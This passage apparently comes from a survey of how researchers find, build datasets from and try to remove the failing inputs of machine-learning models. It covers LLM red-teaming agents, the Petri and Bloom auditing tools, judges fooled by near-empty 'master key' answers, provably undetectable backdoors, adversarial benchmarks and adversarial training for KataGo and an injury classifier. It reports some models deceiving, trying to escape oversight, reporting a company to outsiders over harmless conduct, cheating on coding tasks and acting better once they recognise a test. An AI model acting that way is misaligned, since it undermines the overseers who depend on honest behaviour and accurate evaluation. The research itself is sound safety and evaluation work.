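There is no fixed rule for whether a language model's answer is a failure, so the searcher names a behaviour, such as inventing facts, and usually has a second model judge whether an answer shows it. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to write prompts that bring out a stated behaviour in another model. They first trained these investigators on examples, then rewarded successful prompts, and added a step that pushed the investigators towards strategies they had not yet used. The investigators' prompts produced invented answers 85% of the time and had a 100% success rate on part of a standard collection of harmful requests. The prompts were readable, unlike the strings of odd characters that some automated searches produce.

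When a behaviour is rare, nearly all scores are again zero. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes a method for this problem from Transluce, a non-profit laboratory where several of these researchers work. The method calculates a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's answers meet a written criterion. According to the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, it draws answers from a separate model to get a smoother reward. This can distinguish prompts that almost produce the behaviour from prompts that are far from producing it, even when a few ordinary samples would give both a score of zero.

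*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, July 2026) catalogues over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour, found by automated search in six models whose parameters are public. A single user message is enough to trigger each one. Some are harmless, as when DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat, and others are dangerous. The researchers sampled many more answers for each pattern to estimate its rate. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of answers and others consistently, so only part of the catalogue consists of inputs that a model reliably gets wrong.

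A prompt that makes the model fail may still be too specific to matter, since no real user is likely to type it. Anthropic has therefore tried searching for categories of queries, a method it calls abstractive red-teaming. The proposer describes a category in ordinary language, and the search looks for categories where many of the model's answers break a stated principle. A category scores well only if the failure recurs across different queries, so the search itself tests for systematic errors.

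### How much depends on the searcher

Anthropic's tool *Petri* (2025) automates whole conversations. A person writes a short description of a situation to test. One model, the auditor, then plays the user and simulates any software the tested model can operate. If one approach doesn't work, the auditor can go back and try a different one. Another model scores the finished conversation.

Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 descriptions, and five models took turns as auditor and judge. This gave 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores for each tested model. The tool brought out deception, help with misuse and attempts to escape oversight. In one of the clearest errors, some models working inside a fictional company with access to its files tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders even when the company was only dumping clean water into the ocean, which the files explicitly described as safe.

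Anthropic warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms, because a model's score for a behaviour covers all the situations, including many that do not try to bring out that behaviour. Its later tool, Bloom, tests one behaviour at a time and reports an elicitation rate, defined as the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. This rate is an average over the conversations the auditor held, whereas an elicitation probability describes a single query. A better auditor can therefore raise the rate without any change in the tested model.

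*BLOOM-WILT* shows how much the results can depend on the strength of the search. Its auditor revises its strategy after each round of scores, and a second component makes the behaviour more likely to appear in the sampled answers. Across four models and eight behaviours, it beat the standard auditor in 30 of 32 combinations and changed which models ranked as safest. For one small model and one harmful behaviour, the average score rose from 51% to 100%. A low elicitation rate may therefore mean only that the search was weak, just as high robust accuracy may mean only that the attack was weak.

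Researchers can measure how often a search misses a failure by planting one in a model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated investigator that examined a model researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The investigator identified the goal in 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%.

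### Realistic inputs

A simulated conversation is useful evidence only if something like it could happen in real use. Realism also matters because many language models can recognise a test and behave better during it. Petri's simulations contained plenty of clues that they were tests. Some messages were dated before the tested model's training data ended, and the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users.

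Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a model that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that look implausible for a rewrite. Anthropic also revised the descriptions by hand. For its own Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate at which a model said it was in a test by a median of 47.3%. The changes also led some models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because the opportunities were now so well hidden that the models missed them. This makes it hard to interpret a fall in measured failures after a test becomes more realistic.

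Giving the auditor material from real deployments helps more with some kinds of test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code to test whether models cheat on programming tasks. This raised their measure of how well the transcripts pass for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, which suggests the artificial setting had not been causing most of it.

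*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that more natural user messages did not make whole test conversations harder to tell from real ones. The test conversations were still recognizable by their harmful subject matter and odd structure. Anthropic has since handed Petri to the non-profit Meridian Labs, and an add-on now runs tests inside the software that surrounds a model in actual use.

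### Failures of the judge

All of these searches rely on automated judges, which make mistakes. In Petri, when the same model scored the same conversations twice, the correlation between its two sets of scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85. As a judge, GPT-5 also rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did.

Random disagreement averages out over many conversations, but a search can find inputs that a judge systematically mislabels as successes. Chowdhury and colleagues found that their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as a harmful recommendation. The searches often exploited errors like this, especially when real examples of the behaviour were hard to find. The researchers had people review the results and revised the judge's instructions until its labels matched the reviewers' labels.

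A judge that marks answers as correct or incorrect is a classifier, so it can have a worst-case dataset too. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that a range of language models acting as judges mark responses with almost no content as correct. It calls these responses "master keys", and as its title indicates, one token can be enough. The true label is clear, since a response that contains no answer can't be correct.

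Such a dataset is also easy to extend. If a judge wrongly accepts a master key on most questions, a tester can attach the same response to thousands of different questions and get thousands of distinct failing inputs with no further search. Measuring how often the judge agrees with people on ordinary answers would not reveal this weakness, because people who try to answer a question seldom submit a blank. But a model in training might well submit one if the judge's verdict is its reward. The paper also presents retrained judges that resist these responses. The larger one reached 95.15% and 86.80% accuracy on two public benchmarks, so good average accuracy does not require the weakness.

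### Failures that no efficient search can find

Even the best feasible search can miss a model's failing inputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a model can have failing inputs close to every ordinary input even though nobody without a secret key can find one in a feasible amount of time.

In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company can return a model with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the model's answer when somebody alters an application in a particular way. Using a secret key, the company can change a few minor details in any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The bank sees nothing unusual on its test set, because applications altered in this way almost never occur by chance.

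Goldwasser and colleagues show that somebody can add such a backdoor to any classifier. They guarantee that a tester who can query both the original model and the altered one as often as they like still can't feasibly find an input on which the two differ. The tester can find the original model's own mistakes in the usual ways, since the altered model shares them, but not the planted failures.

The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a string of digits that the holder of a secret key can attach to a message. Anybody can check that it is genuine, but nobody without the key can feasibly forge one. A search is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If an efficient search could find the planted failures, somebody could use it to forge signatures. Nobody has proved that forgery is infeasible, but much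 of computer security relies on this assumption. Trying every possible input would eventually expose the backdoor, but it would take far too long.

This guarantee covers testers who can only query the model. For two simple learning methods, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even a tester with all the parameters and the training data can't efficiently tell a model with a backdoor from an honestly trained one. The company follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The proofs rely on other problems that researchers believe are hard, including one about grids of points in many dimensions. They apply to networks with a single hidden layer, not to the deep networks that people use for photographs or language.

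The result also limits what testing can show about robustness. Suppose some training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers. If that method had an undetectable backdoor, there would be another classifier for which every input was close to one it got wrong, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust classifier.

In all of these constructions, somebody plants the failures. The proofs give no reason to think that ordinary training produces failures that are equally well hidden, and existing methods could find the weaknesses in KataGo and in the automated judges. The planted failures also lack the kind of pattern that made the Go strategy easy to pass on. In the construction based on signatures, even a tester who obtains as many altered inputs as they like can't feasibly use them to make a new one.

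## Datasets that people build against particular models

Several research groups have published datasets of inputs they chose because a particular model got them wrong. Others can run their own models on these inputs to see whether only one model fails on them or many do.

Researchers can build these datasets by filtering, which means running the target model on many existing inputs and keeping the ones it gets wrong. Or they can ask people to write new inputs and test each one on the model until it fails. Unlike slice discovery, neither method requires the failures to fit a common description, but researchers still need to check the labels.

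### Filtering photographs

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built a dataset called ImageNet-A from unaltered photographs. They used 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and left out those that are easy to confuse, so that every error would be a glaring one, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. Their targets were two versions of the network ResNet-50. For the dragonfly class, they proceeded as follows:

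1. They downloaded 81,413 dragonfly pictures from iNaturalist, a website where users label photographs of animals.
2. They ran both networks on ten crops of each picture. They removed the picture if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. This left 8,925 pictures.
3. They allowed each particular confusion, such as one animal for another, to appear at most 15 times, so that a few common mistakes would not dominate. This left 1,452.
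4. They went through these by hand and picked 80 clear pictures that showed only one of the classes. They say that they could have picked hundreds more.

The full dataset has 7,500 pictures. The ordinary ImageNet test set would have been too small to draw from, because some classes would have had no pictures left after the second step.

The two target networks get every picture wrong by construction. Other networks did little better:

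| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| New ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152, a larger version | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50 with about ten times as much training data | 11.41% |
| DeiT-base, a network of a quite different design | 28.2% |
| People (estimate) | About 90% |

Ordinary networks usually get at least 90% of normal ImageNet pictures from these classes right. The new ResNet-50 had the same design as the targets but was trained separately, so the failures were not specific to one training run. DeiT-base avoided more than a quarter of these failures, which suggests that some depended on the design. All of these networks date from 2021 or earlier.

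Hendrycks and colleagues also noticed patterns after looking at tens of thousands of candidate pictures. Networks associated snow with shovels, and feeders with hummingbirds. A network classified different frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. These patterns still need to be tested on new pictures.

### Writing until the model fails

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used the second method on natural language inference. In this task a model reads a passage and a statement, and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Paid workers wrote the statements. One accepted item started from a passage that defines a melee weapon as one for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons:

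1. A worker received the passage and the label "definitely incorrect", and had to write a statement that deserved this label but would fool the model.
2. The worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat."
3. The model answered "definitely correct". If it had given the right answer, the worker would have tried again, up to ten times.
4. The worker explained why the statement was false.
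5. Two other people labelled the item. One chose "definitely incorrect" and the other chose "neither". A third person agreed with the writer, so the item went into the dataset.

In this round, the model's answer differed from the writer's intended label on 16.59% of the statements, but the other readers confirmed an error on only 8.07%. This last step, the label check, therefore removed about half of the apparent failures.

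Nie and colleagues ran three rounds. After each round, they trained a stronger model on the new data and had people try to fool it. For the second and third rounds, they trained several similar networks and picked one at random for each attempt, so workers could not exploit the quirks of a single network. The table gives the percentage of items each model got right. Guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Ordinary test set (SNLI) |
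|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, the target in round 1 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 |
| RoBERTa, the target in round 2 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 92.8 |
| RoBERTa, the target in round 3 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 92.9 |
| RoBERTa, trained on ordinary data only | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 |
| XLNet, trained on data from all three rounds | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 91.8 |

The fourth row is the best test of whether the first round's failures were specific to BERT. The RoBERTa model in that row was never a target and had not seen any of the new data. It got nearly half of BERT's failures right, so many of them were specific to BERT, but it still scored 45 points lower than it did on ordinary items. BERT did worse than guessing on the items that people wrote against RoBERTa.

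Two years later, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested newer models trained only on ordinary data. On the second and third rounds, only the largest versions of a model called DeBERTa did better than guessing. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) labelled the items by hand with the kinds of inference they require, so that people can count a model's errors separately for each kind.

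### Question sets for language models

Question sets for language models differ in how strictly they require models to fail. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular award in 2010. The person who wrote a question saw answers from four OpenAI models and needed only one of them to be wrong to keep the question. A second person then had to reach the writer's answer independently.

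A question could be included even if three of the four answers to it were right, so the dataset did not have to defeat any particular model. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right. To check whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's models, Wei and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which comes from a different developer. It got 28.9% right, which suggests that they were not. But Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined only 1%. Of the questions each model attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o about 38%. It is also unclear how much the selection rule added to the difficulty, because questions about obscure facts would have been hard without it.

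Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used a stricter rule for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 questions from specialists in dozens of subjects. They ran each proposed question on leading language models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Reviewers with graduate training assessed the surviving questions, and then the organisers and other experts decided which to approve. The models were badly overconfident about their wrong answers.

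In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 got 8.0% of the full set right, and its o3-mini got 13.4% of the questions without pictures right. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 reportedly got 61.4% of the questions without pictures right. The o1 score isn't directly comparable with the other two because the full set includes questions with pictures.

The dataset seems to be hard for one generation of language models. Phan and colleagues found low accuracy for every leading model they tested, but some of those models should have done well if the questions had captured only the quirks of the models used to filter them. Scores then rose more than fourfold in about a year and a half, when they should have stayed low if the questions had captured a weakness of language models in general.

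The questions are hard for most people too, so a low score may only mean that the models of early 2025 knew too little. ImageNet-A is better evidence of a weakness peculiar to models, because people find its pictures easy. The rise in scores may also overstate how much models improved, since most of the questions are public and could have entered later training data. Phan and colleagues keep some questions private to check for this.

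The rise in scores is consistent with the claim about fixed classifiers. If nobody changes o1's parameters, it will do just as badly on these questions in 2030. Claude Opus 5.5 is a different model, and the 38.6% of text questions it got wrong are a new worst-case dataset for it, although the answer key may be wrong for some of them.

ZeroBench, a 2025 set of picture puzzles meant to be impossible for the models of the time, may be staying difficult for longer. AnotherWrapper's *Zerobench Main Pass At 5* (2026), a list compiled from published evaluations, put the model Kimi K3 first in October 2026 with 23%. That figure needs some caution because the list is a secondary source. A "pass at 5" score also usually gives credit if any of five attempts is right, so the score for a single attempt is probably lower.

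### The same mistakes in different models

If a dataset consists of model A's failures, model B's score on it is

$$1 - \Pr(\text{B wrong} \mid \text{A wrong})$$

A dataset built against one model is hard for another only to the extent that both make the same errors. Images altered to fool one network often fool others, and recent measurements show that language models also share many mistakes on ordinary questions.

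*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. The paper attributes the agreement to shared misconceptions, often about an attractive wrong option. A wrong answer key would also produce such agreement, because models that all chose the right answer would be marked as making the same mistake.

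The paper also counted how often a majority vote of 15 models was right:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of 15 models | 84.3% |
| Best single model | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

If 15 models were each 75% accurate and made independent errors, a majority vote would be about 98% accurate, so overlapping errors are a good explanation for the much lower result. But only 1.6% of the questions were missed by all 15 models, while the best model missed 9.5%. So for about five-sixths of the questions the best model missed, at least one other model was right. A dataset of questions that one model gets wrong can therefore be several times larger than a dataset of questions that every model gets wrong.

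Forecasts show a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about the future. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while typical values between human forecasters are 0.1 to 0.3. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made almost no difference.

Even unrelated models would make some of the same mistakes, because some questions are hard for everybody and some wrong answers are tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to correct for this. Each model answers every question in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, five times. The paper pairs up two models' answers and measures how often both give the same wrong answer. It then compares that rate with the rate expected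 from the two models' error rates and from how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide.

For example, suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong, independently of each other. Both are wrong on 4% of questions and at least one is wrong on 36%, so both are wrong on 11% of the questions that at least one gets wrong. If two wrong answers to the same question match half the time, the models should give identical wrong answers on about 5.6% of those questions. A much higher rate would suggest that the two models are unusually alike.

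The overlap also seems to grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar, and that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthens the trend. If this continues, a dataset built against one leading model should cause more errors in other leading models than similar datasets did in the past.

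### Are these datasets fair?

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) argues against using these datasets to compare models. Suppose models A and B each get 200 of the same 10,000 items wrong, with no errors in common. The models are equally accurate, but on a dataset of A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores 100%, and on a dataset of B's failures the scores are reversed. A developer could therefore reach the top of a ranking with a model that is different from the target model but no better, for instance by avoiding the target's training data.

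They also object that the filter removes every skill the target has already mastered, so a new model could lose one of those skills and nobody would notice from its score. In a footnote, they accept that a worst-case dataset exists for any model with some test errors, since a benchmark could consist entirely of those errors. They call such a benchmark potentially unreasonable.

Phang and colleagues tested the objection with a filtering program called AFLite. It trains many simple classifiers on a target model's internal representation of the items, removes the items that these classifiers mostly get right, and repeats until few more can be removed. The researchers filtered four language datasets once for each of 18 target models, then ran all 18 models on every filtered version.

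Filtering made the datasets harder for every model. On MNLI, for example, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the researchers filtered it with a strong version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. But the ranking of the models depended on which model the researchers filtered with. Almost every model fell several places when they filtered with a model built on the same base, and none rose.

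Chance could explain some of the reshuffling in the rankings. When all 18 models score between about 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places, even if the dataset is not biased against it. Phang and colleagues also found that stronger models still tended to rank higher on the two datasets where filtering had less effect. They recommend testing many models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the target's score. They also suggest combining several different targets, which might reduce the bias against any one of them.

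Bowman and Dahl suggest an occasional competition in which people attack several models and the organisers compare how hard it is to find valid failures for each. Nie and colleagues recorded one such measure, the number of attempts workers needed per passage, which averaged 3.4 in the first round and 6.4 in the second, when the target model was stronger. Unlike a model's score on failures collected against another model, this number doesn't depend on which model the organisers attacked first.

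For everyday comparisons, Bowman and Dahl prefer ordinary test sets with better labels and far more items. They estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as much data as detecting one from 80% to 81%.

The objection matters much less to someone who wants to know whether a particular model has failures. A dataset of A's failures is good evidence about A, as long as the labels are right.

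### Ambiguous items and wrong labels

Selecting items that a model seems to get wrong also selects items with bad labels. Suppose 1% of 10,000 items have a wrong label, and a model gives the true answer to 98% of all items. It will seem to fail on 98 of the 100 mislabelled items and will really fail on 198 of the others, so about a third of its apparent failures are label errors. For a model with 99.5% accuracy, the share rises to about two-thirds.

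Phang and colleagues saw this effect with ambiguous items. Five people had labelled each item in two of their datasets. The stronger the model used as a filter, the less the labellers agreed on the remaining items. It is unclear how many of the contested items were mislabelled, how many were ambiguous, and how many were just hard enough that a careless reader would get them wrong.

Contested items can still be useful if researchers score a model on how well it predicts the split in people's answers, such as 60% for one label and 40% for another, instead of on a single label. This would measure something real, but it wouldn't help to build a worst-case dataset, which needs items with one true label. Phang and colleagues also say that combining several target models would not solve the problem, because selecting items against any of them favoured contested ones.

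Careful checking can keep the share of bad labels low. Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 finished SimpleQA questions to a third person, whose answers differed from the official ones 56 times. Of these disagreements, 15 were mistakes by the automated grader, and 13 came from incomplete answers or misread sources. The other 28 were real problems with the questions, so about 3% of the dataset is probably faulty. Faulty questions would account for few of the errors of a model that gets 60% of the questions wrong, but for most of the errors of a model that scored 97%.

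Ordinary benchmarks are not necessarily cleaner than datasets built against particular models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that found invalid questions at rates from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K. Vendrow and colleagues removed or corrected only about 9% of their GSM8K sample, so the rate depends heavily on what a reviewer counts as invalid.

### Repeating the process

Nie and colleagues hoped that people could keep adding failures and training new models indefinitely. Researchers call this a dynamic benchmark. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out what such a process can guarantee. Their model makes generous assumptions:

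1. Developers train a classifier that has an error rate of at most *ε* on the current data.
2. People find all of its errors on the distribution that matters.
3. The organisers mix the original data and the errors of every classifier so far in equal parts. This becomes the data for the next round.
4. At the end, the classifiers vote and the majority answer counts.

The majority vote is wrong only where at least two of the three classifiers are wrong. This is rare because each classifier must do well on its predecessors' errors, so any two share few mistakes. The first classifier errs on at most a fraction *ε* of the inputs. Its errors make up half of the second round's data, so the second classifier can err on at most a fraction 2*ε* of those errors, and the two are both wrong on at most 2*ε*² of all inputs. The same reasoning gives at most 3*ε*² for the first and third classifiers, and 6*ε*²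 for the second and third. If the original data match the distribution that matters, the vote therefore errs on at most 11*ε*² of the inputs. With *ε* = 2%, three rounds lower the upper bound on the error rate from 2% to 0.44%.

Shirali and colleagues prove that further rounds need not help. However many there are, and however the organisers weight the data and the votes, there are cases in which the final error rate is at least

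$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8}$$

With *ε* = 2%, this is one input in 20,000. The cause is a kind of forgetting, because each set of errors makes up a smaller part of the data as the organisers add more sets. With 50 equal parts, a classifier could get one whole part wrong and still have an error rate of 2%.

The theorem shows only that a stall can happen, so Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10 images and 50 times on sentences from SNLI. They kept only items that one fixed model had classified correctly, which made a perfect score possible, but the vote's error rate still levelled off above zero. Runs that started badly tended to stay bad even after more rounds.

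Bad labels make this worse. In a second version of the model, some items have random labels that no classifier can learn. If their share is larger than *ε*, these items soon make up a substantial part of the data, because classifiers keep getting them wrong and people keep reporting them. Later classifiers then train on data that no longer represent the original task.

A more complicated design guarantees a lower error rate, on the order of *ε*³, but needs nine rounds of data collection. The organisers run the three-round process, collect the errors of its majority vote, and use them to start another three-round process. After three such processes, a final vote combines the three majority votes. There are again cases in which the error rate gets no lower than *ε*³/2.

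## Attempts to remove the failures or prove their absence

A developer who finds inputs that a model gets wrong can train it on them with the correct labels. Training changes the parameters and so produces a new fixed classifier with its own error region. A high score on the old failures is weak evidence about the new model, because nobody chose those inputs to test it. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, a defender has a large advantage when the attacker has to go first. To find out whether the repair worked, somebody has to search again for inputs that the repaired model gets wrong.

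### Training on the failures

Adversarial training turns this into a loop:

1. Freeze the model and search for inputs that it gets wrong.
2. Confirm the correct labels.
3. Mix the failures with ordinary training data and continue training.
4. Freeze the new model and search again.

For small changes to photographs, a program can run this loop thousands of times within one training run. It attacks each batch of pictures using the current parameters *θ*, then adjusts *θ* to reduce the loss on the attacked pictures:

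$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the search near a given picture, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on what the search finds. Developers used this training to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to about 75% under changes of up to 8/255. But Goodfellow notes that the training generally does not reduce the error rate on unaltered pictures and often increases it. An attacker who finds one mistake and repeats it therefore does at least as well as before.

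When the search covers more than small changes, each round takes much longer.

### Defended Go programs

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for the Go program KataGo. KataGo had lost almost every game to an opponent that lured it into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring. Go seemed a favourable case for defence because KataGo is far stronger than any human player, an opponent has few legal moves to choose from, and people can easily teach a novice to defend against the ring attack.

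KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence in December 2022, by starting a small share of KataGo's self-play training games, at first 0.08%, from hand-made positions based on the attack. By May 2023, this training let KataGo beat the original opponent in 94.1% of 2,000 games without any search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But the researchers who had trained that opponent then trained it further against this version of KataGo, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

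Tseng and colleagues repeated the search on the December 2023 version. One new opponent used another form of the ring and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. A second exploited a different weakness with the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it, so a group of the opponent's stones that had seemed dead survives. The developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Another ring attack won 75% of games at 4,096 visits against the May 2024 version.

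For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and repair. In each repair, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It usually learned to beat that attacker in more than 95% of games, and it kept beating the earlier ones. The final attacker still won 59% of games against the final defended program at 4,096 visits.

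The researchers also trained two new attackers that had never played the intermediate versions. When the defended program used 512 visits, more than enough for superhuman play, they won 81% and 91% of games. More search helped the defended program here, and the first attacker won only 4% of games when it used 4,096 visits. The defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With equal search, the original won 66% of its games against the defended version.

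The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suspected that this made large rings hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals. A ring attack trained against it won 78% of games, even when the program used 65,536 visits per move.

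| Defended program | Its search per move | New attacker's training compute, as a share of the defended program's | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 visits | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (gift attack) | 512 visits | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 visits | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 visits | 9% | 75% |
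| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of repair | 512 visits | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds of repair | 512 visits | 9% | 91% |
| After nine rounds of repair | 4,096 visits | 26% | 59% |
| After nine rounds of repair | 65,536 visits | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 467% | 78% |

The last attacker's compute looks high because the transformer program had little training and the figure includes the compute used for the original attacker. The extra training against the transformer took less compute than the transformer's own training.

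These percentages are upper limits on the effort needed to beat each program, because a better training method might find an attack that takes less.

All the attacks except the gift attack still used rings. In *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, an online discussion of these results, KataGo's developer explains why training on some rings did not protect against others. Rings differ in size, in the groups inside and outside them, and in how many moves each group has left before capture, so the number of combinations is huge. Rings rarely occur when KataGo plays itself, and what it learns from ordinary fights does not seem to carry over. Each attacker finds and exploits one or two weaknesses and gains nothing by finding the rest.

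The developer's best guess about the gift attack is instead that the network learned that the shape is harmless and applied this too widely. The same shape is fairly common in normal games, where the rule about repetition almost never matters, and the network's predictions for these positions do not change when someone changes the rule.

People can avoid both mistakes. An amateur can counter a ring by capturing the weak group inside it in time. Tseng and colleagues use this to define a low standard of robustness, which a program fails if it loses games that an ordinary player could save by taking over for a few moves. None of the defended programs met this standard.

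Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defences. They suggest that a much larger collection of attacks might eventually cover the weaknesses, or that programs could learn against a varied population of opponents. Evidence for the second idea from other games is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that such training made agents in a two-player fighting game harder to exploit, but people could still beat them fairly consistently with simple strategies such as blocking and well-timed low kicks. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), which studies competitive Pokémon, opponents trained against each of four leading agents won about 100% of their games. One of those agents had won matches against a player who qualified for the world championships.

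The ring weakness may still exist in current Go programs. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke Jie, who has won eight world Go titles, said in a livestream that people can now beat the strongest programs with deliberately chaotic play. This is a player's claim, not the result of a controlled test.

### A filter for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to remove the failures from an ordinary text classifier. A language model added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and the classifier had to block the new sentence if it described a new physical injury to a character. They counted it as an error when the classifier let such a sentence through.

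Ziegler and colleagues trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, then collected failures in three ways. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe, a language model paraphrased those passages, and contractors rewrote other passages with a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements, sorted by how much they would lower it. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data so far, keeping the total number of examples the same.

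They compared the classifiers on 100,033 new excerpts and continuations, of which 2,447 were injurious:

| | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious continuations missed | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a new failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a new failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

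Adversarial training had no measurable effect on ordinary data. Two misses among 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so a real improvement could have gone unnoticed. The classifiers missed so few injuries largely because they blocked any continuation with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of being injurious. They also blocked about a quarter of the harmless continuations as a result.

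After the training, contractors took about twice as long to find each new failure, but they kept finding them. The inputs that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, so most of these failures probably came from old weaknesses that the training had missed rather than new ones it had created.

In September 2022, Redwood Research, which ran the project, published a reassessment saying that its first announcement had been too positive. One researcher had needed only about 40 minutes with the tool to find a blatant failure, in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of being injurious. The classifier missed an injury in only about one in every 50,000 ordinary test items, so random sampling would have found failures very slowly. However, the researcher wrote both the excerpt and its continuation,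 so the example shows that the classifier has blatant failures but not that the story generator would ever produce this one.

Redwood Research suggests several reasons for the disappointing result. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline, because their task was to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. The researchers also updated the model only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. And the classifier may have learned to recognise the style of the attacks instead of injuries, which would explain why contractors needed more time even though performance on ordinary text did not improve.

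It is hard to tell how much a better-run project would have achieved. The model had only 304 million parameters and did not learn the attack data well. With the blocking threshold at 50%, it labelled as harmless more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites, most of which people had labelled injurious. Redwood Research does not regard the project as evidence that adversarial training cannot work.

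### Checking every input in a set

A search that finds no failures may have missed some. Exact verification rules this out for a stated set of inputs, usually by calculating the worst score that any input in the set can produce.

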